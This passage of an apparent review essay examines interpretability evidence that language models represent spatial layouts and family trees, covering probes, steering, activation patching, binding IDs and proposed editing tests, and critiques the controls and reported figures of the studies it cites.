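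Finally, Tehenan and colleagues tried steering. They added the arrow for one relation to the hidden state at the last position in the text, just before the model had to name a direction, and counted how often it named the one they had added:

| Above | Below | Left | Right | In front | Behind | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 62% | 5% | 74.3% |

Steering worked worst for "behind", which is one word, and never failed for "to the left of", which is longer than "in front of". These results count against their suggestion that "in front of" is harder to steer because it has several words.

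The high scores show that these arrows affect what the model writes, but they are weak evidence that the model's picture of the scene changed. Adding the arrow for "above" right before the answer may just make the word "above" more likely. A stronger test would add the arrow while the model is still reading, then ask where the table is relative to the cup. If the model's picture had changed to put the cup above the table, the answer should be "below", a word that the arrow for "above" shouldn't make more likely on its own.

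### Trees and objects linked through others

Positions that the text doesn't state seem harder to read from hidden states. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of at most 0.38 for objects linked only through other objects. Even at 0.38, typical errors are almost 80% as large as those from always guessing the average.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, had more success with trees. Each prompt described a small tree whose nodes had random numbers, so nothing about the number 5 indicated where it belonged. The model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained to reason in writing, had to write out the path from one node to another. The researchers took the hidden states for the numbers in its final answer and fitted a matrix *B* such that

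distance in the tree between *i* and *j* ≈ ‖*B* *h*ᵢ − *B* *h*ⱼ‖

*B* squeezes the hidden states into a few dimensions, where nodes near each other in the tree should be close together. A second probe predicted each node's depth, or how far it was from the root. Both probes did better than the same probes trained on scrambled trees. When Dawes and colleagues moved from trees with one or two levels below the root to trees with three or four, the distance probe still worked well, but the correlation between predicted and true depth was only 0.2 to 0.3.

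Dawes and colleagues conclude that the model represents distance more robustly than depth. But a probe could get many distances right just from the order of the written answer, because two nodes that are three places apart in a correct shortest path are also three steps apart in the tree. This simpler explanation would account for why distance carried over to larger trees. It would also explain why the probe did better when the model's answer was correct, which they treat as a hint that the model needs this structure for the task. Order can't explain everything, since some tasks required visiting three nodes in turn, and those paths can double back. Taking the hidden states before the model has written anything would be a cleaner test.

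### Before the first line of a drawing

In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) examined models' hidden states before the models wrote anything, to see whether those states already contained a layout for the picture the model was about to draw. They tested eight open models trained only on text and code, which had to write short programs that draw pictures on a canvas of 24 × 24 squares. A prompt might ask for a house on a hill without specifying where anything goes.

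Each model draws a slightly different picture every time, so the researchers averaged its attempts. They divided the canvas into 36 blocks and calculated the share of attempts in which the model drew something in each block. They then trained a linear probe to predict these 36 numbers from the hidden states for the prompt.

A prompt about a house on a hill already suggests a layout, so Nedungadi and colleagues gave the same kind of regression just the words of the prompt. The hidden states did better for all eight models, by 0.16 in R² on average. For two of the strongest models, they then split the layout into what the other seven models also tended to draw and what was peculiar to that model:

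| | From the prompt's words | From hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B, shared layout | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4 32B, its own variation | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 27B, shared layout | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 27B, its own variation | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The models' own variations were consistent enough from one attempt to the next that a perfect probe could have scored around 0.9, but the probe found nothing. Before a model draws, its hidden states seem to contain a general idea of where a house on a hill goes, but not the particular picture it is about to draw.

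The models apparently decide the rest as they go. When the researchers moved a shape in the code of an otherwise complete picture, GLM-4 32B kept drawing 85% of the time, compared with 44% when they left it alone.

Unlike this task, a relational puzzle fixes the layout in its text, so the model doesn't have to choose one. The absence of a plan in this task is therefore not evidence that models fail to represent layouts in puzzles. The comparison with the prompt's words is more useful for research on puzzles, because most probing studies of puzzles don't include such a comparison.

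### Who does the composing?

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can work out an object's position on a grid even if the model hasn't. Suppose that the hidden state for "fork" contains the step from the cup to the plate, (1, 0), and the step from the plate to the fork, (0, −1), but the model never combines them. A probe that gives each step a weight of 1 gets (1, −1), the correct position of the fork relative to the cup. It would do so in every story and have an R² of 1. Generations add up in the same way, with +1 for a parent, 0 for a sibling and −1 for a child.

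Testing on new combinations of directions doesn't solve this problem, because a probe that does the addition itself will get those right too. A more helpful test is to give the same probe the facts in the input and measure how well it does without the model. *CueClash* (2026) includes such a comparison for a model that reads pictures. A linear probe predicted the distance of objects in a scene with an R² of 0.93 from the model's hidden states and 0.87 from exact measurements of the 2D image. A more flexible predictor reached 0.95 from the same measurements, which makes the 0.93 much less impressive.

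If a probe can get the position by adding two parts of a hidden state, the model's next layer can too. That makes the information potentially useful to the model, but it doesn't show that any layer does the addition.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly by patching, which replaces some of a model's hidden states with states from another text. They gave 11 open models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) two relations between three people, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion parameters could generally infer the unstated relations, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

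In one experiment, the other text was about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. Qin and colleagues replaced the hidden state for the first "Beth" with the one for "Eve". The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the state had recorded that Eve is Daisy's daughter, the model should have named Daisy as her mother. The hidden state apparently contains a name and a role, here the middle person in a line of three, but not the names of the person's relatives. The two parts add together, so the difference between the states for one name in two roles gives a vector that can make two other people swap roles.

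Another experiment tested whether the model itself combines the relations as it reads. The researchers used a second text, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", in which Carol is Alice's sister. They took the hidden states for the second half of this text and put them into the first text, where the second half is worded the same but Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If the model works out Carol's relation to Alice as it reads, the answer should change to "sister". If it stores only the link between Beth and Carol, the answer should still be "granddaughter".

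The models' answers mostly fit "granddaughter". The models seem to store the links one by one and combine them when a question requires it. Some answers shifted toward the other text, most clearly in family trees, so the models may combine some links in advance.

On this account, when a probe recovers a complete map from the hidden states before the question comes, the probe may have assembled that map itself. The models could still have a world model in the sense used here, since they answer from a set of links between people that represents the family. But it would be more like a list of relatives than a drawn tree, and the list doesn't have to be consistent. Qin and colleagues changed a few of the stored links and got a model to answer that Alice's daughter is Beth but that Beth's mother is Daisy.

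### Words and codes

Another objection is that the probe may be detecting the words rather than the situation they describe. Barenholtz found this for much of the geography, and the effect of first names on gender is a similar case. In puzzles, careful design can prevent most of this problem. Tehenan and colleagues paired every object with every relation, so the probe couldn't learn that chandeliers tend to be above things. The random numbers in *H-Probes* and the three-letter names in Qin's experiments serve the same purpose. But the relation words remain, and a probe can use them whenever the text states the relation it has to predict.

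Linear probes can also miss structure in the hidden states. A probe that tests for a fixed step for each relation suits a grid, where one step left is the same everywhere, but not a family tree, where a father can have several sons. Adding the same "son" step to his position would put them all in the same place.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Relational Structure Fixes Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, show how much this can matter. They trained small language models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each, so this is stored genealogy again. They then tried three kinds of probe on families they had not used to fit the probes. One looked for a fixed step, and another for a fixed linear transformation from a person to the relative. The third was bilinear, which means that it scores a pair of people by multiplying both hidden states with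 a matrix for the relation:

score = *s*ᵀ *M* *o*

Here *s* and *o* are the hidden states of the two people, and each relation has its own matrix *M*. In a model that had learned to infer unseen parents from the facts about their children, the bilinear probe was right more than 95% of the time in the middle layers. The other two probes were right about a third of the time or less, which is about what a probe would get by using only the family and the relation, not the person. A researcher who tried only those two might have concluded that the model had no usable representation of the families.

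The matrices also combined the way the relations do. In these families a mother's husband is the father, and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave a matrix that worked for "father". This result is harder to attribute to the probe alone, because Kim and colleagues fitted each matrix separately before multiplying them. But a more flexible probe can compute more of the answer itself, so success with a bilinear probe needs stricter controls than success with a linear one.

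### Controls

Four controls address most of these objections, and the studies use them very unevenly:

| Control | What it can expose | Studies that used it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Random or scrambled labels | A probe with enough weights to fit anything | Dawes and colleagues, Nedungadi and colleagues |
| An untrained model, or the words alone | Information that was in the words all along | Barenholtz, Nedungadi and colleagues |
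| Held-out groups or combinations | A probe that memorized its training examples | Gurnee and Tegmark, Barenholtz, Dawes and colleagues, Kim and colleagues |
| Entities linked only indirectly | A probe that reads a nearby relation word | An and colleagues, Dawes and colleagues |

With random labels, the researcher trains the probe on positions unrelated to the stories. If the probe still does well in the test, it must be memorizing something, such as a fixed position for each name. Nedungadi and colleagues matched hidden states with the wrong prompts, and R² fell to about zero, as it should.

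An untrained model has the same layers as the trained one but random weights. It has learned nothing about space or families, yet its hidden states still mix the words of the text, and a probe can often recover some of them. If a probe can read something from the untrained model, finding it in the trained model is not evidence that training put it there. The studies in the second row used the words alone, a similar but slightly less strict check, because even random layers can combine words in ways that make them easier to read.

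Testing a probe on new combinations of relations is more demanding than testing it on new objects. Tehenan and colleagues tested their probe on new objects, but with the same six relations as in training, and they report none of the other three controls. For the cup puzzle, one could train the probe on every pair of directions except "left, then above" and then check the position it predicts for the fork when that pair comes up.

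Indirect links matter most for relational puzzles, because the puzzles test whether a model can compose relations, but the evidence for these links is also the weakest. The probes of An and colleagues did poorly, and those in *H-Probes* may have succeeded partly because of the order of the written answer. A convincing test would use invented names, read the hidden states before the model answers, and probe for a relation that no sentence states. It would also run the same probe on a plain list of the stated facts, to measure how much of the composing the probe can do by itself.

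## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses in its answer. For example, *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B lists of characters, each with one trait. A probe applied to the hidden states for one character's description could read that character's trait and usually the previous character's too.

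A patching experiment tested whether the model uses the second copy of a character's trait, which is carried in the hidden states for the next character's sentence. One list contained "Alice is funny. Bob is cool", and the question was whether anyone in the list is tall. In a second version, Alice was tall. Copying the hidden states for Alice's sentence from the second version into the first shifted the model toward "yes". Copying the states for Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The model evidently looks up Alice's trait in Alice's own sentence.

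The copy in Bob's sentence can matter for other questions, though. When the question was who came after Alice, patching the next character's sentence did shift the answer. An intervention therefore only supports a claim about the kind of question the researcher asked.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, had described how such a gap could arise. Suppose that a layer adds to each word's state a transformed copy of the state before it:

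new state of word *i* = state of word *i* + *A* × state of word *i* − 1

A probe can read a feature from either term, but later layers may depend on only one of them, so editing the other would have no effect. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the feature, because the researcher may have edited the wrong term.

### Patching one family story

Patching can also trace where in the network a relation matters. Curth and colleagues did this with family stories like the following:

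> Leo is Mia's brother. Max is Leo's brother. Sam is Max's brother. Therefore, Sam is Mia's

The next word should be "brother". If Max is Leo's father instead, he is Mia's father too, and Sam is her uncle. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original story and save every hidden state.
2. Change the second "brother" to "father" and run the model again. Its prediction should change to "uncle".
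3. Run the changed story once more, but replace the hidden state for one word at one layer with the saved one. Let the model recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Measure how far the prediction returns to "brother".
5. Repeat for the other words and layers.

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next word a score. Let *D* be the score for "brother" minus the score for "uncle". Then

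recovery = max(0, (*D*_patched − *D*_changed) / (*D*_original − *D*_changed))

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Run | "brother" | "uncle" | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Changed story | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Changed story with one state patched | 9.5 | 9 | 0.5 |

The recovery score is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5, so this one hidden state brings the model halfway back. A score of 1 means a full return and 0 means none. The formula turns negative values into 0, so a patch that pushes the model further toward "uncle" gets the same score as one that does nothing. The formula also compares only two words, and the patched model might rank a third above both.

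Patching the changed word before the first layer always scores 1 because it restores "brother" to the text. Patching the final word after the last layer also always scores 1 because it restores the original answer. The layers in between are more informative. If patching the changed word still works at a middle layer, either later words have not yet received the relation or the final word will get it directly from the changed word. If patching the final word already works there, all the information about the relation has reached that word. If neither patch works well, the information is spread over several words.

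### More layers for longer chains

Curth and colleagues generated 100 test stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops, 900 in all. They tested open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with 117 million to 14 billion parameters. Each of the 14 possible answers was a single token, so the models had to work out the answer in one pass through their layers.

The researchers first looked at when an answer becomes readable. They fed the final word's hidden state at each layer into the model's own output step, a method known as the logit lens. They used this instead of a trained probe, which might do some of the composing itself. In every model, the readouts gave family words a very high probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers. But "mother" counts as a family word even when the answer is "uncle", so this only shows that the model has identified what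 kind of word comes next.

Most of the smaller models seldom found the correct answer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. We would expect this if each extra link takes extra layers, but also if the models recognized short, common combinations quickly and were less confident about long ones.

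Phi-4-Reasoning also shows that an answer readable at earlier layers can be missing at the last one. Its top readout was correct for up to half of the ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but for 10% at the last layer, where the top prediction was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the model was trained on a different prompt format.

Patching takes far more computing, so the researchers used fewer models and about 30 stories per setting. They kept only stories in which changing the relation flipped the model's prediction, whether or not either prediction was right. In longer stories, information about the relation generally began to spread to other words at an earlier layer.

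In the main set of stories, the information also reached the final word earlier on average, so the process may have started sooner without taking longer. The original stories in that set also contain only brothers and sisters, while the correct answer in the changed versions is always "uncle" or "aunt". A model could switch from "brother" to "uncle" just by noticing a word that isn't "brother" or "sister". Curth and colleagues therefore repeated the test on stories with more varied relations. In those stories, the information still spread earlier but did not reach the final word earlier, which is better evidence that longer chains take more layers to combine.

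### Models trained on the puzzle

The pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that the researchers trained on 1,000 family stories. In some models they adjusted every weight, and in others only the attention components, which move information between words. Both kinds learned to solve stories of up to ten hops, including stories with combinations of relations that were not in the training data.

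| | Light training | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | As good as on shorter ones | Worse |
| Predicting ordinary text | Mostly preserved | Lost |
| Correct answer emerges later for longer chains | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Combines information over more layers for longer chains | Yes | Yes, using more of the network |

Shortcuts may partly explain the good results on 11 to 15 hops. The families have only three generations, so a chain that long must include many sibling links, which usually leave the answer unchanged.

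Both kinds of trained model also started combining relations before the end of the story. Information about an early relation appeared in the hidden states for later relation words, and some of it reached the answer through those states. Working ahead was useful in training because every story asked about the two ends of the chain. An ordinary language model could be asked about any part of a story, and in the experiments of Qin and colleagues, such models mostly kept the links separate until they were needed.

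These results are decent evidence that the models, at least the trained ones, compose relations step by step, but not that they store a family tree. A model that kept only a running result, such as "so far, father", and updated it at each link would produce the same pattern. Each story had only one question, and the recovery score is based only on the answer to it. To test for a tree, the researchers would have to ask the same model about other pairs, such as Max and Mia, without letting it read the story again.

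### Positions that fade before the answer

An and colleagues carried out both probing and interventions on spatial tasks. One task was to find the relation between two objects linked through others. In another, the model had to track which way someone faces after a series of turns, and in the third, where a point ends up after moves, reflections and rotations. The researchers wrote each task in English, Chinese and Arabic, with 2,000 training items and 200 test items per language. The models had to choose among four options by giving a single letter. These are the English results, with the share of correct answers followed by the probe's R² at the best layer:

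| | Object relations | Turns | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 50.0% / 0.31 | 23.0% / about 0 | 55.5% / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 49.0% / 0.37 | 28.0% / about 0 | 62.0% / 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 4.0% / 0.38 | 2.0% / about 0 | 2.0% / 0.39 |

For turns, both measures suggest Qwen didn't track the direction, since its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. For object relations, a higher R² wasn't accompanied by more correct answers. Positions were slightly easier to read from the tuned version of Qwen in Arabic than in Chinese (R² of 0.26 against 0.24), but it answered 31% of the Arabic questions correctly, compared with 47.5% of the Chinese ones.

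The paper's text and tables don't always agree. For moves, the text reports an R² of about 0.25 near layer 16, but the table has 0.40 at layer 20. For turns, the text reports values below 0.15, but the table has slightly negative ones. The table lists positions in the base version of Qwen as most readable at layer 31, but Curth and colleagues list the same model with 28 layers. For two of the three models, the Chinese and Arabic probe results for moves are identical to the last digit, which is very unlikely for separate datasets. The most important result here, 0.37 at layer 19 for object relations in the tuned version of Qwen, is the same in the text and the table.

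Positions were most readable in the middle layers and much less so in the last ones. An and colleagues conclude that the models build a layout but integrate it poorly into the final decision. However, a model that used its layout perfectly could show the same pattern. The last layers only have to produce a letter, and once the model has matched the position to an option, such as C, it no longer needs the position. Checking whether the correct letter becomes readable as the position fades would help distinguish the two explanations.

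An and colleagues report causal results only for moves. They reversed one step, for example from left to right, and copied hidden states from that version into the original. The answers shifted toward the position that the reversed step would give, most strongly at layers 14 to 18. The researchers call the shift systematic but don't say how often the answer changed. They also describe how they built such pairs for object relations, but they report no results. So for object relations, the task closest to a relational puzzle, we know that a probe can partly read positions, but not whether the model uses them.

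They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on moves and 29% on turns, while removing other features had almost no effect. No model got more than 28% of the turn questions right, so accuracy can't have dropped by 29 percentage points. If it dropped by 29% of its original value, it fell to about 20% at most, which is below the level of guessing. The models tended to favor north and east, so the removed features may have contributed more to that bias than to tracking direction.

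### Llama's 4%

Llama-3-8B seems to encode positions without using them. They were as readable in its hidden states as in Qwen's, but it answered only 8 of the 200 English questions about object relations correctly.

But guessing among four options would give about 50 correct answers, and the probability of getting 8 or fewer by guessing is far below one in a billion. Most likely, Llama often began its reply with something other than a letter, and the scoring counted only the first word piece. This would also explain why it scored close to zero on all three tasks in all three languages. An and colleagues write that they took the most likely of the four letters as the answer, but under that rule even a model with no information about the layout should score around 25%.

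The 4% therefore can't show whether Llama uses the positions. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the four letters would be more informative. A score near 50% would mean it was about as good as Qwen but had trouble with the format, while a score near 25% would mean the readable positions didn't help it answer.

### Tying a name to its facts

To use a family's relations, a model has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom. Adding features together isn't enough. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a sum of "duck" and "capybara" is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck. Similarly, a sum of "Ana", "Ben" and "mother" doesn't specify who is whose mother.

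Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found one solution that models use. They worked mostly with LLaMA-30B and short texts, such as one with a sentence placing Alice in France's capital and another placing Bob in Thailand's. The model marks the name and the country in each sentence with matching vectors, which the researchers call binding IDs and which work like luggage tags:

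state for "Bob" ≈ vector for the name + name tag 2

state for "Thailand" ≈ vector for the country + country tag 2

When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping tags and leaving the names and countries alone. These are the percentages of answers that were correct according to the original text:

| | Question about the first person | Question about the second |
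|---|---|---|
| No change | 99 | 100 |
| Country tags swapped | 0 | 3 |
| Name tags swapped | 0 | 1 |
| Both swapped | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

The fourth row is the most convincing because swapping both kinds of tags restores the correct answers. If swapping tags only damaged the hidden states, swapping both kinds should do more damage than swapping one.

The tags also work across topics. In texts with three people, where guessing is right a third of the time, the researchers replaced the tags with ones taken from texts about fruit, and the model still got 80% right, compared with 88% with tags from the original task. But they also found a question format for which the model used a different mechanism.

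*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter version of the swap, which changes the tag only at the name in the question. It estimates the tags from half of the names and tests them on the other half, so a changed answer can't be due to something peculiar to the names used to find the tags.

With more people, models mix several methods. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated them with pairs of texts like these:

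> Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

> Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the hidden state for the final word of the second text into the first, just before the model looks up the answer. The new answer reveals what that state contained:

- "Jam" means that it contained a position, because Ann's pair comes second in the second text and the second pair in the first text is Joe and jam.
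- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself.

All three methods occurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 pairs, position worked well for the first and last pairs but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the model often chose a neighboring pair. A formula that mixes the three methods predicted Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone reached 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

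This suggests another reason long family stories are hard. A model may wrongly attach a relation to someone in the next sentence, and this error would look like a failure to compose relations even if the model composed them correctly.

Families also require more than one fact per person, since Ben has both a mother and a brother. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes that hidden states are organized like a grid, where each cell stands for one entity and one relation and yields the matching attribute. For Ana's family, the cell for Dora and "father" would yield Carl. Of the binding results, this is the closest to a symbolic solver's list of facts. But each cell covers only one link, so the model would still have to chain several links to find that Ana is Dora's grandmother.

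Some sentences overload these mechanisms. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to link "food" both to Alice as the preparer and to Bob as the consumer. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at recalling who did what, and much larger open models often failed, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, usually got both versions right. Findings about binding in small open models may therefore not hold for frontier models.

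### Many local rules

All of this evidence is compatible with a model that never represents the family as a whole. On the rival account, the model has many narrow rules, each of which uses a small part of the text to make some answers more likely. One rule might favor "uncle" when "father" and "brother" appear in neighboring sentences. Another might rule out male answers when the last relation is "sister". As in the Othello network, individual rules can be wrong as long as together they usually favor the right answer.

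Such rules would pass most of the tests above. Changing "brother" to "father" would change the answer, because some of the rules depend on that word, and patching would trace the word's influence through the layers. Longer chains could take more layers because more rules have to interact. A probe could recover a layout by adding up the outputs of many rules.

An and colleagues found some evidence that fits this account. Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features they identified were shared between their tasks, and they conclude that the models have no unified representation of space. But the tasks are quite different, and the models couldn't do one of them. The binding tags count against the most extreme version of the account, because a tag that works for both fruit and countries isn't a rule about particular words. The model could still use a general method to tie facts to names and then rely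 on local rules to combine them.

### Editing one relation

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when a researcher edits a single relation inside the model and then asks about the whole family. Take the puzzle in which Ana is Ben's mother, Ben is Carl's brother and Carl is Dora's father. Suppose we edit the hidden states so that Ben is Carl's father:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
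|---|---|---|
| Who is Ben to Carl? | brother | father |
| Who is Carl to Ben? | brother | son |
| Who is Ana to Carl? | mother | grandmother |
| Who is Ben to Dora? | uncle | grandfather |
| Who is Ana to Dora? | grandmother | great-grandmother |
| Who is Ana to Ben? | mother | mother |
| Who is Carl to Dora? | father | father |

If the model answers from one shared representation, the first five answers should change and the last two should stay the same. If it relies on many local rules, the edit will affect only some of them. The model might then answer that Ben is Carl's father but still Dora's uncle, and no single family would fit all its answers. Contradictions like this can also occur without an edit, so the researcher first has to check that the unedited model answers all seven questions correctly.

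In the nearest precedent, which used real cities, *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) edited the hidden states of GPT-Neo, a small language model, so that the coordinates a probe read for Tokyo moved toward those of Buenos Aires. A classifier trained to name the country from the last layer then scored Argentina and Brazil higher and Japan, China and South Korea lower. Scores for countries in the same region moved together, as expected if the model uses a shared map, but not far enough to change the classifier's answer. A single feature for South America could also explain the shift, and the classifier's scores aren't the model's own output.

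Chen and colleagues also tested how editing a city's coordinates in the hidden states affected the model's own next word. Moving the coordinates further from the truth reduced the model's accuracy at naming the country almost to zero, while making them more accurate raised it by only about 0.2 percentage points. This could simply mean that the edit damaged the hidden states. Damage would be less likely to explain a successful edit to Ana's family, because that edit must produce five specific new answers and leave two unchanged.

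The best time to edit is after the model has read the story and before it sees a question. The researcher can then ask all seven questions from the same edited states. An edit at the first layer amounts to changing the word in the text, so any model that can solve both versions of the puzzle will pass. An edit just before the answer may only make one word more likely, which is the problem with the steering experiment by Tehenan and colleagues.

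Even then, a pass is easier to interpret than a failure. While reading, a model may have worked out that Ana is Carl's mother and stored that as a separate fact. Editing the link between Ben and Carl afterward would leave the old conclusion in place, even though the model did represent the family. A model may also store one link in two places. Qin and colleagues got contradictory answers when they edited a few links. Those answers fit local rules, but they also fit a list of relatives in which the researchers had updated only one of two entries. To tell these apart, they would have to find and edit both entries, then check whether the model's answers about the rest of the family change to match.
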